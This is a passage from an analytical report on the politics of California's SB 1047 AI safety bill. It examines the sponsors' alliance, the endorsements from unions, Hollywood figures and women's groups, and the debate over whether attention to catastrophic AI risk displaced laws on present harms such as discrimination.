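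The sponsors' figures were therefore too high, though they correctly showed supporters ahead. People also described the figures less carefully as they repeated them. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported the Binder result as 77 percent of California voters "favoring the bill", although the Binder question had described a proposal without naming SB 1047. *Help spread the word!*, a campaign page for social media creators, claimed the support of "80% of Americans", apparently using the YouGov figure for registered voters.

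### A shared view of AI risk, or only a shared text

The alliance may have rested on a common view of AI risk. All three sponsors defended the safety duties as well as the parts closest to their own work. Olle welcomed "preventative safety measures" in May and said in August that the bill could prevent serious harm. Calvin praised the bill for making AI accessible to academics and startups. CalCompute combined safety and access, since its researchers would have studied how to deploy large models safely. Economic Security also kept supporting the bill after the CalCompute cluster had been reduced to a plan, though it would have had good reason to lose interest by then if it had joined only for CalCompute.

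Alternatively, the sponsors may have agreed on a text while wanting it for different reasons. Astral Codex Ten gives the most direct evidence, describing Economic Security as outside the AI safety movement and reporting that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wish list with the movement's. This is weak evidence by itself, because the account came from anonymous sources and was partly a joke. But the bill's structure supports it, since the Legislature could have deleted CalCompute and the pricing rules without changing any of the safety duties, or deleted the safety duties and still built a public cluster.

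The sponsors' statements on the Assembly vote also differ as this second account would predict. Hendrycks talked about reducing the risk of critical harm as models became more powerful, while Olle talked about Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power".

Their views of competition were even further apart. Hendrycks told Time that competitive pressures were "the largest risk factor", because companies racing each other have less reason to be careful. Economic Security wanted more competition, and designed its proposals to help smaller companies challenge the large ones. The $100 million threshold let both sponsors support the same bill. The number of startups below it could grow without new safety duties, and a company that grew large enough to compete in building the most powerful models would have had to test them.

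The second account fits better overall, but Economic Security also seems to have cared about safety. The sponsors all believed that the largest AI companies should not decide for themselves what was safe. In the Action Fund's poll, two-thirds of voters said they did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety. Olle made the same point repeatedly in August and September. People can hold this belief whether they are more afraid of an engineered pandemic or of a monopoly.

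Economic Security's sponsorship is therefore poor evidence that progressive economic groups had come to fear human extinction from AI. It is also evidence against the view that SB 1047 was purely an effective altruist project, because CalCompute and the pricing rules were in the bill from the day Wiener introduced it. Part of the alliance continued after the veto. When Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection again listed Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as sponsors, now alongside the Secure AI Project.

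## Why unions, Hollywood figures and women's groups backed the bill

Two unions registered support for SB 1047 while it was in committee. Most of the other endorsements from labor, Hollywood and women's groups came in September 2024, when the bill had passed the Legislature and awaited Newsom's signature or veto. These later letters mostly argued that experts had warned of grave dangers and that large technology companies would not regulate themselves. *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024) described the Hollywood campaign as the first organized celebrity effort for AI rules beyond the entertainment industry's own interests.

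The letters to Newsom were sensibly timed. He had said in mid-September that with a bill like this one, "it depends on who the last person on the call was" (Los Angeles Times, *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI*, 2024). In several of the letters, supporters reminded him that they were his allies.

| Endorser | Date in 2024 | Form | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
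| Iron Workers' district council | By 2 April | Registered support | None on the list |
| SEIU California | By 18 June | Registered support, brief appearance at the hearing | None on the list |
| Fund Her | About 9 September | Letter to Newsom | Guardrails will come too late once AI can think independently |
| SAG-AFTRA | 10–11 September | Letter to Newsom, post on X | Performers already know AI's dangers, and the public needs protection |
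| National Organization for Women | By 11 September | Letter to Newsom | Experts' warnings, and harms that would fall hardest on vulnerable groups |
| NAVA, a voice actors' group | 19 September | Joint letter to Newsom | The industry has failed to regulate itself |
| More than 125 entertainment figures | 24 September | Open letter | Grave threats that concern everyone |

### What the endorsers said

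The committee lists give names and positions without reasons, so the motives of SEIU and the Iron Workers are mostly guesswork. Neither had an obvious stake in the bill. Ironworkers might even gain from a boom in data-center construction, so self-interest does not easily explain their support. They seem to have kept supporting it. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, still named them as supporters on the day of the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), although the council had dropped off the June list.

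Three organizations wrote to Newsom in early September, and Garrison Lovely, who covered the bill for The Verge, obtained their letters and published them on 11 September. The best known of the three was SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers. In its letter, according to Lovely, the union outlined the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons, cited its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, and called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

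This argument has a gap, since SB 1047 would have done almost nothing about deepfakes or stolen likenesses. The union was arguing by analogy. Its members had been among the first people hurt by AI that companies released without enough care, so it believed the warnings about worse to come. That experience is a reasonable basis for suspicion, but it does not show that the warnings about bioweapons were right.

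The National Organization for Women (NOW) is the largest feminist organization in the United States, with around 500,000 members. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers experts described "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". She did not explain how in the passages that Lovely quoted. The claim is plausible for some critical harms. A long blackout, for example, would be especially hard on people who need care at home and on their caregivers, most of whom are women. NOW had previously supported bans on nonconsensual deepfakes. Nunes told Lovely that she was worried about how unregulated AI could affect women and saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

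Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California, came closest to the safety groups' argument. It wrote of a "race to develop the first independent thinking AI" and warned that after that point "it will be too late to impose safety guardrails". This concern about losing control of AI went further than much of what the sponsors said in public. Fund Her's founder, Valerie McGinty, also gave a more familiar reason. She told Lovely that social media had done children harm that was hard to reverse, and that she did not want to be "stuck playing catch up again". NOW also compared AI to social media in its letter.

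In *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress*, Ayrapetyan and Friedlander (2024) asked the governor to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on transparency about the data that developers use to train generative AI. Tim Friedlander was president of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), and Evelina Ayrapetyan was a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy. AB 2013 was the more natural cause for voice actors, who have a direct interest in knowing whose recordings a company has used. The letter presented the two bills as complementary and defended both in terms of fundamental rights, an unusual argument among SB 1047's supporters. It also said that the bills already reflected compromises by the public and civil-society organizations. Although the letter refers to "undersigned organizations", Ayrapetyan's signature as a fellow does not establish that the center endorsed SB 1047.

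### The union's position and its members' signatures

SAG-AFTRA supported the bill as an organization. It wrote to Newsom and, on 10 September, posted a call for support on X. The open letter of 24 September was separate, and people signed it as individuals. The signatories included the union's president, Fran Drescher; its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland; its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher; and 12 members of its national board. People better known for work other than acting also signed, including the directors J.J. Abrams and Ava DuVernay, the producer Shonda Rhimes and the songwriter Diane Warren.

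Press coverage tended to treat the two letters as one. After the veto, the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that many SAG-AFTRA leaders and members had signed a letter but did not mention that the union had sent its own. A reader could easily have concluded that SAG-AFTRA had no official position.

The union's letter doesn't show what its 160,000 members thought of the bill. Unions usually take positions on bills through their officers and staff, and Lovely mentions no member vote in his reports. He does report that at least 11 members, including Mark Ruffalo, Alyssa Milano and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, had posted in favor of SB 1047 before the open letter came out. Those posts and the board members' signatures suggest real enthusiasm among prominent and politically active members, but they are weak evidence of what the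 rest thought.

### "Protecting everyone"

A week before the open letter, Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles to sign two bills that the union wanted much more than SB 1047. Both concerned digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness.

AB 2602 targeted contract clauses that let a company replace a living performer's work with a replica without a reasonably specific description of how it would be used, and without a lawyer or union representing the performer. SAG-AFTRA explained that AB 1836 required consent from a dead performer's estate and removed existing exemptions for film, television and other audiovisual works. Fortune (2024) noted that the bills wrote into state law the AI protections actors had won in their 2023 strike. KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024) reported that the Motion Picture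 Association, which represents the studios, had opposed the bills as expensive and bad for innovation.

Suppose a background actor with no lawyer or union signs a contract that lets the studio put a digital copy of her into later scenes without specifying which ones. Under AB 2602, the studio could not enforce that clause. SB 1047 would not have helped her, however large the model that made the copy, because losing a day's pay falls far short of the bill's definition of a critical harm. SB 1047 might have applied if someone had used the same model to shut down a power grid, which AB 2602 does not cover.

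The open letter made this difference its main point. It thanked Newsom for the two replica bills, then said that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". That description is accurate, since the bill gave performers no special rights and addressed harms that would have fallen on the general public.

The line also served a political purpose. The governor had just signed two Hollywood bills on replicas in front of the cameras and could have felt that he had done what Hollywood asked. The letter made clear that those bills had not settled the matter. Lovely quoted an anonymous person in touch with the celebrities as saying that some of them suspected he felt this way and thought "Newsom has played them", while others trusted him to sign SB 1047.

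People usually discount an endorsement from someone who stands to benefit. SB 1047 offered actors nothing, so their union's support for it was more persuasive than support for AB 2602 would have been. Lovely found 18 other state and federal AI bills on the union's list for 2024, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its industry. He concluded that the union's support was becoming "much more than a marriage of convenience".

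The union was probably sincere in backing SB 1047, but it put much more effort into the two digital replica bills. SAG-AFTRA sponsored both. Its vice president, Jodi Long, testified in July for Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1836, and Fisher lobbied the governor's office. In the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024), Crabtree-Ireland called AB 2602 "one of our top legislative priorities". The union's known help for SB 1047 came after both houses had voted.

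SAG-AFTRA's later choices also suggest that performers' own interests remained its priority. In March 2025 it was a sponsor of AB 412, a bill on the use of copyrighted work in AI training. Later that year the union praised another new California law on likenesses. Its president by then was Sean Astin, one of the board members who had signed the open letter. In March 2026 the White House published an AI policy framework that would stop states from making their own rules. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'* reported the union's support for it. A union can back a framework for what it offers performers and dislike other parts of it, but this support would be odd for an organization deeply committed to state laws like SB 1047.

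### Explanations for the support

The 2023 strike is the best-documented explanation for SAG-AFTRA's involvement. It lasted 118 days, and Lovely described AI as perhaps the biggest obstacle to ending it. The studios eventually agreed to obtain performers' informed consent before making digital replicas, and to pay for them. Jason Winston George, a board member who had been on the negotiating team, told Lovely that actors were "the canaries in the coal mine" and had become acutely aware of how much AI would change. He said he wanted guardrails on AI but was not afraid of it. The union had needed a long strike to get a consent rule, so it had good reason to doubt that AI companies' voluntary promises would be enough.

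But the strike cannot explain why SEIU, the Iron Workers or NOW joined, and not every union with the same experience joined. The Writers Guild of America also struck in 2023, partly over AI, but the sponsors did not name it among the bill's union supporters. Although they listed unions only as examples, they would probably have mentioned a guild that famous.

Distrust of large technology firms is the most common theme in the endorsers' statements. It appears in Nunes' account of NOW's motives and in McGinty's complaint about "Big Tech executives skimping on AI safety". The open letter asked Newsom to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". Distrust was enough to persuade the comedian Adam Conover, who doubted the rest of the case for the bill. In his video, he dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but he supported the bill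 because he thought the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. Like Economic Security, he saw the bill mainly as a check on powerful companies.

Distrust of the tech industry was too common to explain on its own which groups backed the bill. The Teamsters, for instance, complained that weak rules on driverless vehicles benefited only "a handful of billionaires in the tech industry". That complaint would have fit in the Hollywood letter, yet the sponsors did not name the Teamsters as supporters of SB 1047.

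There is little evidence that unions backed the bill for its whistleblower protections, though these would seem a natural attraction, since protecting workers from retaliation is a large part of what unions do. Lovely credited the provision with winning over two OpenAI whistleblowers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, but he did not attribute that motive to any union, and the passages he quoted from SAG-AFTRA's letter are about other things. The provision may have mattered to SEIU or the Iron Workers, whose reasons are unknown, but it was at most a minor consideration for the September endorsers.

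There is direct evidence that the sponsors recruited some of the celebrity support. On their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, they asked creators and influencers to record short videos, even just thirty seconds long, calling on Newsom to sign, and to tell other influencers about the campaign. They offered talking points, a draft script and feedback on the finished video. Some of the actors' posts may well have started this way. By the day of the veto, the sponsors' press contact was also arranging interviews with Fisher, Astin, George and Ruffalo.

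The page is much weaker evidence about the organizations. According to the page, Newsom had two weeks to decide, so it dates from mid-September. Its news section already linked to Lovely's report on the letters from SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her, so the page cannot have prompted them. The sponsors may have approached the three groups privately before then. That would fit with three very different organizations writing to the governor within a few days of each other, and with two of the letters comparing AI to social media. But the comparison was common, and the bill had just reached the governor's desk, which could have prompted the letters on its own.

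Recruitment also does not show that the people recruited were insincere. Lovely's anonymous source said one of the signatories had written the open letter, but the source was close to the celebrities and had an obvious reason to say so. Astin also sent Newsom a long letter of his own. Campaigns ask for support because people who agree with them often do nothing until asked, and CalChamber presumably recruited the Flasher Barricade Association in the same way.

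These groups were probably willing to help because they distrusted the industry and had recent experience of AI or social media. An organized campaign with a deadline probably explains why so many acted in the same month. No similar conclusion is possible for SEIU and the Iron Workers.

### Unions with other priorities

After the veto, the sponsors also listed two large union bodies as supporters: the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) and the California Federation of Labor Unions, also known as the California Labor Federation. Neither was on the committee lists, so if the sponsors were right, both joined late and without the publicity that SAG-AFTRA attracted. The claim is plausible, but the sponsors wanted their coalition to look large, and their list doesn't show when or how either body gave its support.

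The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, criticized Newsom, telling the Los Angeles Times, "His favorite word is 'innovation.'" The paper described her member unions as worried that AI would replace jobs and distrustful of companies that profit from content other people produce. Those concerns are about harms that are already present or close to it. The next year, Gonzalez (2025) wrote to Newsom on behalf of the federation in support of SB 7, a bill that would have required human review when employers used automated systems to discipline or fire workers.

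The Teamsters' AI priority in 2024 was driverless trucks. Newsom had already vetoed one bill requiring a human operator in autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and he announced his veto of the union's second attempt on 28 September, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. The danger to drivers' jobs was specific and close, since the state had just released draft regulations that could allow testing of driverless trucks on its highways. The union's lobbyists could probably have written a letter for SB 1047 as well, but it would make sense if they used their influence with the governor on trucks instead.

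In a third dispute, journalists' unions opposed a deal expected to provide $250 million over five years, partly for local journalism and partly for AI research. Lawmakers had chosen the deal over proposals to make Google and Meta pay for news, and the unions had no part in negotiating it.

None of these unions seems to have objected to SB 1047. Each was working on a bill that, unlike SB 1047, would affect its members' pay or jobs within a few years. For most of the session, SAG-AFTRA also focused on two other bills that it badly wanted. It began its public campaign for SB 1047 in September, after both had passed the Legislature.

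### Publicity and expertise

A skeptic could say that the film stars who urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047 brought it a great deal of attention but no knowledge of machine learning, and that the resulting coverage was inaccurate. In *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*, Crimmins told Daily Dot readers that SB 1047 would "further limit deepfakes", which it would not have done. This misunderstanding was predictable, because actors were the bill's public face and Newsom had just signed two bills on replicas.

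Some of the celebrities' statements were also too general to help anyone judge the bill. Ruffalo called for "a modicum of oversight" instead of waiting for harm. Gordon-Levitt suggested that the industry move as fast as it could while being careful not to break anything. Both views are sensible, but they would justify a bill much weaker or much stronger than SB 1047.

Lovely's anonymous source replied that the signatories were "very, very smart people", many of whom had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular provisions. At least some had clearly studied it. Astin, who had recently earned a master's degree in public administration, argued in his letter that SB 1047 was still needed because no other bill sought to regulate the largest language models and the computer clusters behind them. He was broadly right that this set the bill apart from the others on Newsom's desk. George's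 expertise was in bargaining over AI with companies that did not want to be bound, which is relevant to whether voluntary commitments work.

In their letter to Newsom, the Hollywood figures referred him to engineers, academics and policymakers rather than asking him to trust actors about AI. They also cited a separate letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies said they believed the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including wider access to biological weapons.

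This defense works only as far as the experts agreed, and they did not. Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, both leading AI researchers, opposed the bill. The Verge at first listed LeCun among the bill's supporters and later published a correction. A signer who relied on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio was following respectable authorities, but she had still chosen them over others, and her fame did not help her choose well.

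The celebrities could tell Newsom with some authority that people he depended on cared about the bill. Several had backed him in the 2021 recall election, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. "We voted for you," they wrote in their letter. The sponsors also counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office that September. But the other side could also point to past support for him. According to the Los Angeles Times, more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the recall.

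## The objection that catastrophic risk drew attention from present harms

On 26 March 2024, a week before SB 1047's first committee hearing, the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained in a letter to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that focusing on long-term catastrophe "unfortunately pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us" (EFF, 2024). This is the crowding-out objection, that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention or political effort away from present harms. Someone who makes this objection believes that SB 1047 left people already hurt by AI worse off, which is a stronger claim than that the bill omitted their problems.

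EFF gave the point one sentence in a three-page letter that was mostly about other problems, and did not name a law or campaign that the bill had displaced.

### Who said this about SB 1047

Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit created by former Google AI ethics researchers, told CalMatters (2024) that SB 1047 showed California lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and too little on preventing specific forms of discrimination. She said the bill "got the most noise for God knows what reason". She would rather lawmakers considered banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination, and she wanted government contractors to adopt standards for technology that might discriminate.

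Khari Johnson, who covered the legislation for CalMatters, said in a podcast interview that he thought most lawmakers could not tell whether the person advising them came from AI safety or AI ethics (Hendrix, 2024, *What's Going On In California?*). If he was right, a legislator who had met with one safety group might have believed she had heard from everyone worried about AI.

Short quotations can make other groups look more critical of the bill than they were. AI Now Institute's *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California* reproduces comments that Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, made to ABC News. She welcomed the bill's attempt to address harms "before they go into the market", then added that many current risks remained unaddressed, such as bias in algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets healthcare. She did not suggest that SB 1047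 had caused that gap. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had stayed off the committee lists, saw "gaping holes" in California's AI law but told CalMatters that the bill's passage was important progress. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against abuses by large technology companies, went further. Its *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) condemned the veto as "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies".

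Four well-known researchers who might be counted as critics of SB 1047 are not on record against it in the statements described here. Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender had criticized talk of existential risk in general since at least March 2023, almost a year before Wiener introduced the bill. EFF's letter quoted an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on why a developer cannot make a model safe against every misuse. The essay was about a different problem, and EFF applied it to the bill. AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, do not appear on the June committee list. General views are an unreliable guide to positions on the bill, as the examples of Myers West and Gordon show.

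The most quoted version of this objection came from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, wrote that "numerous critics" wanted the legislature to focus on concrete risks, but the only one he quoted was Lofgren. Few civil-society organizations were on record making the objection.

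### Limited public attention

People have used the objection to mean at least four things: that public attention is limited, that legislators' time and influence are limited, that talk of catastrophe flatters AI companies, and that a state can appear to regulate AI while people already harmed get no remedy. The argument about public attention runs like this:

1. The public and the press can pay only so much attention to AI policy.
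2. SB 1047 took a large share of that attention and directed it toward catastrophe.
3. Without the bill, much of that attention would have gone to present harms.
4. So SB 1047 left present harms with less attention than they would otherwise have had.

Attention is not a fixed quantity, contrary to the first premise, because a public fight between famous scientists and large companies can attract readers who would never have looked at an article about California's AI bills. CalMatters started with SB 1047 and then spent most of its report on other bills, including one on discrimination. Hendrix noticed that his podcast might give SB 1047 too much time and moved on to bills about children and elections. These are only two examples, from outlets that were already interested in AI policy.

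The claim that catastrophic risk took up the attention is half right. CalMatters wrote that SB 1047 had "without question" received more attention than any other AI bill that year, and Hendrix said it had taken "most of the oxygen". But a good deal of the argument was about startups, open-source software and whether companies would leave California, rather than about catastrophic risk or present harms.

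The third premise is the weakest, because a reporter who had not been writing about SB 1047 might as easily have covered a new chatbot or Nvidia's share price as biased hiring software. The next section discusses survey experiments on a separate question, whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms.

Even if the conclusion is true, less attention does not necessarily mean fewer laws. CalMatters described several "sleeper hits" that passed with little publicity. One would have required companies to provide free tools for detecting AI-generated content, and another would have required state agencies to assess the risks of using generative AI. Publicity also attracts opponents, as it did for Wiener, so a civil-rights lobbyist might reasonably have preferred to work while the industry was paying attention to something else.

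### Limited legislative effort

The argument about lawmakers is more serious because it concerns what the Legislature did. It also depends on political capital, the goodwill a politician can use up by pushing something controversial.

1. Legislators have limited time, staff and political capital.
2. SB 1047 used some that bills on present harms needed.
3. Without SB 1047, legislators would have spent it on those bills, and more of them would have become law.
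4. So SB 1047 cost Californians some protection against present harms.

The first premise clearly holds for an individual legislator, but it is less clear that the Legislature as a whole was near its limit. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking California's Proposed AI Legislation* followed 30 AI bills in 2024 and found that 20 passed both houses. *California's Approach to AI Governance*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, counted 18 AI laws enacted that year. SB 1047 clearly did not use up the Legislature's capacity to regulate AI. But these totals do not answer Hanna's complaint that a particular kind of law was missing, since laws on other subjects would not help someone the police had arrested because of a bad facial-recognition match.

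The second premise is weak because political capital mostly belongs to individuals. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely 2024) quotes someone working on the bill as saying that Wiener had "lost a lot of relationships and political partners" over it. Those were Wiener's relationships, and legislators with other bills still had their own. The objection is more plausible for two people. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 2930, the main bill on AI discrimination, and also chaired the Assembly committee that rewrote much of SB 1047, so she had to spend time on both bills. Governor Newsom had to decide how often he was willing to defy the same companies. A fight over SB 1047 might have made him more reluctant to sign other bills they disliked, or it might have made signing those bills easier, since he could veto the one the companies hated most.

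The industry had limits too. Every hour that a company's lobbyist spent on SB 1047 was an hour not spent attacking something else. I would not make much of this, if only because—

as CalMatters reported—Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI managed to lobby against both SB 1047 and AB 2930.

The third premise holds only if some bill failed because of SB 1047. The obvious candidate is AB 2930, which Bauer-Kahan withdrew after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and which the next section examines. But Veena Dubal, a law professor at UC Irvine who studies technology and marginalized workers, told CalMatters that the bill failed because of technology companies' power over the Legislature. If she was right, it would probably have failed even without a debate over catastrophic risk.

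### Flattering the companies

Critics of existential-risk talk have often pointed out, about the AI industry in general, that anyone who warns that a company's product might shut down the power grid is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. EFF did not make this point in its letter on SB 1047, nor did Hanna or Myers West in their published comments.

Part of the case for the bill relied on AI companies' own warnings, which were weaker evidence if the companies were exaggerating. Wiener's reply to Lofgren on 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), cited documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about the danger that their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024) argued that every company likely to train a covered model believed, "or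 says it believes", that its best models might soon pose severe risks. But Wiener also cited sources with no model to sell, including Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is also evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe were mainly good advertising. If they were, the companies should have welcomed a bill that treated their products as potentially catastrophic. A company can enjoy the publicity and still dislike the legal duties, but while that is a good reason to distrust its publicity, it does little to justify exempting the company from those duties.

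### The appearance of regulation

The remaining version of the objection is that after signing a famous AI safety law, a governor can tell voters that the state has dealt with AI, even though a job applicant rejected by a biased program is no better off.

Some critics thought SB 1047 looked stronger than it was. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote *California SB 1047* for the Transparency Coalition, which wants rules on training data. They complained that the bill had never addressed that subject and that lobbying had since turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus relayed the ethicist Carissa Véliz's list of what the August amendments had removed, including a new state agency and the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Kohler more cautiously described the change to the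 Attorney General's powers as a narrowing of enforcement before harm occurs.

Véliz complained that the bill had become too weak on catastrophe, which is almost the opposite of the objection that it focused on catastrophe too much. Neither she nor the Transparency Coalition showed that anyone would lose a remedy, and SB 1047 expressly preserved existing ones. The danger would have come later, if legislators had decided that AI needed no more laws. Bauer-Kahan, at least, told CalMatters that she planned a stronger discrimination bill for the following year. Because of the veto, nobody knows how the Legislature would have acted with SB 1047 in force.

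### The supporters' replies

Wiener's main reply was that his bill had not replaced any other. He told Lofgren that Congress often combines proposals on a subject into one large package, but California legislators consider bills one by one and rarely expect any of them to solve a whole problem. Legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that session, and about 30 were still under consideration. He listed nine that he said addressed discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation, and added that he had supported his colleagues' work on these problems.

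The list is less balanced than that description suggests, since eight of the nine bills concerned deepfakes, digital replicas or other AI-generated content. Only AB 2930 concerned discrimination, and none dealt with job losses or environmental damage, two of the five harms Lofgren had named. The list gave Wiener a good answer to the charge that California was ignoring present harms altogether, but it was less persuasive for people concerned mainly with bias or work.

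Lessig, a Harvard law professor, compared the objection to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it does nothing about floods. This is a fair answer to Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 ignored other risks, but not to EFF's objection, because a wildfire bill could hurt flood victims if it used up the emergency budget. The two sides disagreed about whether SB 1047 used up anything comparable.

Supporters also stressed that the safety duties fell only on the largest developers. A small civil-rights group or local software company would therefore have had no compliance costs. The narrow scope matters less for political effort, because a law that covers a few companies can take as much of a committee's time as one that covers thousands, particularly if those few can afford good lobbyists.

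A better reply is that some of the bill's tools could have addressed both catastrophic risk and present harms. Its internal reporting channel, for instance, would have been open to complaints about illegal discrimination. Johnson told Hendrix that people he had interviewed from the safety and ethics communities agreed on testing before release and on protecting whistleblowers. Lofgren also supported the whistleblower rules, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them in their long letters to lawmakers. The audits would have helped less with present harms, because auditors would have checked compliance with SB 1047, and a model that passes every test for helping with bioweapons can still rank job applicants by race.

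### Were the harms speculative?

The objection is much stronger if the catastrophes were imaginary, because then any attention they drew was wasted. Several opponents argued that they were. In April, Dean Ball described models committing crimes on their own or escaping from data centers as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law" in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). The same month, Chamber of Progress dismissed "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality" in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024). Lofgren wrote more cautiously that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, citing a paper by Kapoor and colleagues on openly released models.

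Lofgren was right that no AI model had caused mass casualties. Lessig replied that nobody had claimed otherwise, since the bill was meant to prevent them. He added that there was equally little evidence of mass casualties from bioengineering, which governments regulate anyway. He answered the argument from history, but not the question of how likely the harms were. The evidence on that in 2024 was mostly expert judgment and early tests. Esvelt expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Anthropic, in a passage Kohler quoted, saw a trend toward serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". These were forecasts by informed people, and a reasonable legislator could have given them a lot of weight or only a little.

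Lofgren called the risks hypothetical, but her stronger argument was that developers did not yet have standardized tests that could show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. Wiener answered that NIST had already published a detailed draft, and that a legislature waiting for complete clarity would never act. Lofgren's point is a reason to doubt how well the bill would have worked, but it does not show that the danger was hypothetical.

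Opponents also attacked fears of human extinction, although the bill addressed smaller catastrophes. Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice all told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. Lovely accused opponents of talking about existential risk to distract people from the bill's provisions. Some probably did, but they were not solely responsible for the confusion, because the Center for AI Safety had made extinction central to its public campaign only a year earlier.

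Even strong evidence that catastrophic harms were likely would not have answered the objection that they drew attention from present harms, because a real danger can still distract people from others.

### The trade groups' letter

On 27 August, the day before the Assembly passed SB 1047, eight organizations wrote to Newsom urging a veto. R Street Institute, which published the letter, signed it with the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. They called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" and noted that nobody had yet used a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) to cause a mass-casualty event.

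They also cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. This was a poor argument against SB 1047, because a person who uses a model to plan an attack on a power station does not need it to learn anything independently.

A day or two later, Chamber of Progress sounded even more like the harms-focused critics. In its *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the group's Todd O'Boyle said lawmakers should address "real-life bad actors and harms" instead of a theoretical scenario. Earlier in August, CalChamber had publicized Lofgren's sentence about discrimination, deepfakes and job losses in its own case against the bill. Hendrix said Hanna's criticism sounded "almost similar" to that of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. In Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven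 AI Bill*, the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley said a more useful bill would focus on "specific near-term harms".

What these critics wanted instead was quite different:

| Critic | Complaint about the bill's emphasis | Preferred course |
|---|---|---|
| EFF | It drew attention from harms "directly before us" | A bill focused on creating CalCompute |
| Alex Hanna, DAIR | Too much on existential risk, too little on discrimination | A possible ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, and standards for contractors |
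| Zoe Lofgren | "Hypothetical" risks ahead of "demonstrable" ones | Further study before any legislation |
| Kenneth Stanley | Too broad, and close to science fiction | A narrower bill on near-term harms |
| The eight signers | "Entirely theoretical" harms | Laws that punish people who misuse AI |

The signers' remedy would work against a fraudster who clones someone's voice. It would do little for a job applicant whom a hiring program rejects because of her race, since nobody set out to misuse the program and the employer may not know it is biased. Protecting her means putting duties on the companies that make and use such tools before anyone complains. The signers objected to SB 1047 because it put duties on developers in advance, so they would have had the same reason to object to a law that protected her.

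Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported AB 3211, a bill that would have required labels on AI-generated content. But Wiener told Lofgren that a number of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills he had listed as addressing present harms. The signers cited similar bills as a reason to veto SB 1047, telling Newsom that the Legislature had already advanced several measures against people who misuse AI.

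## Whether the bill displaced laws on discrimination and work

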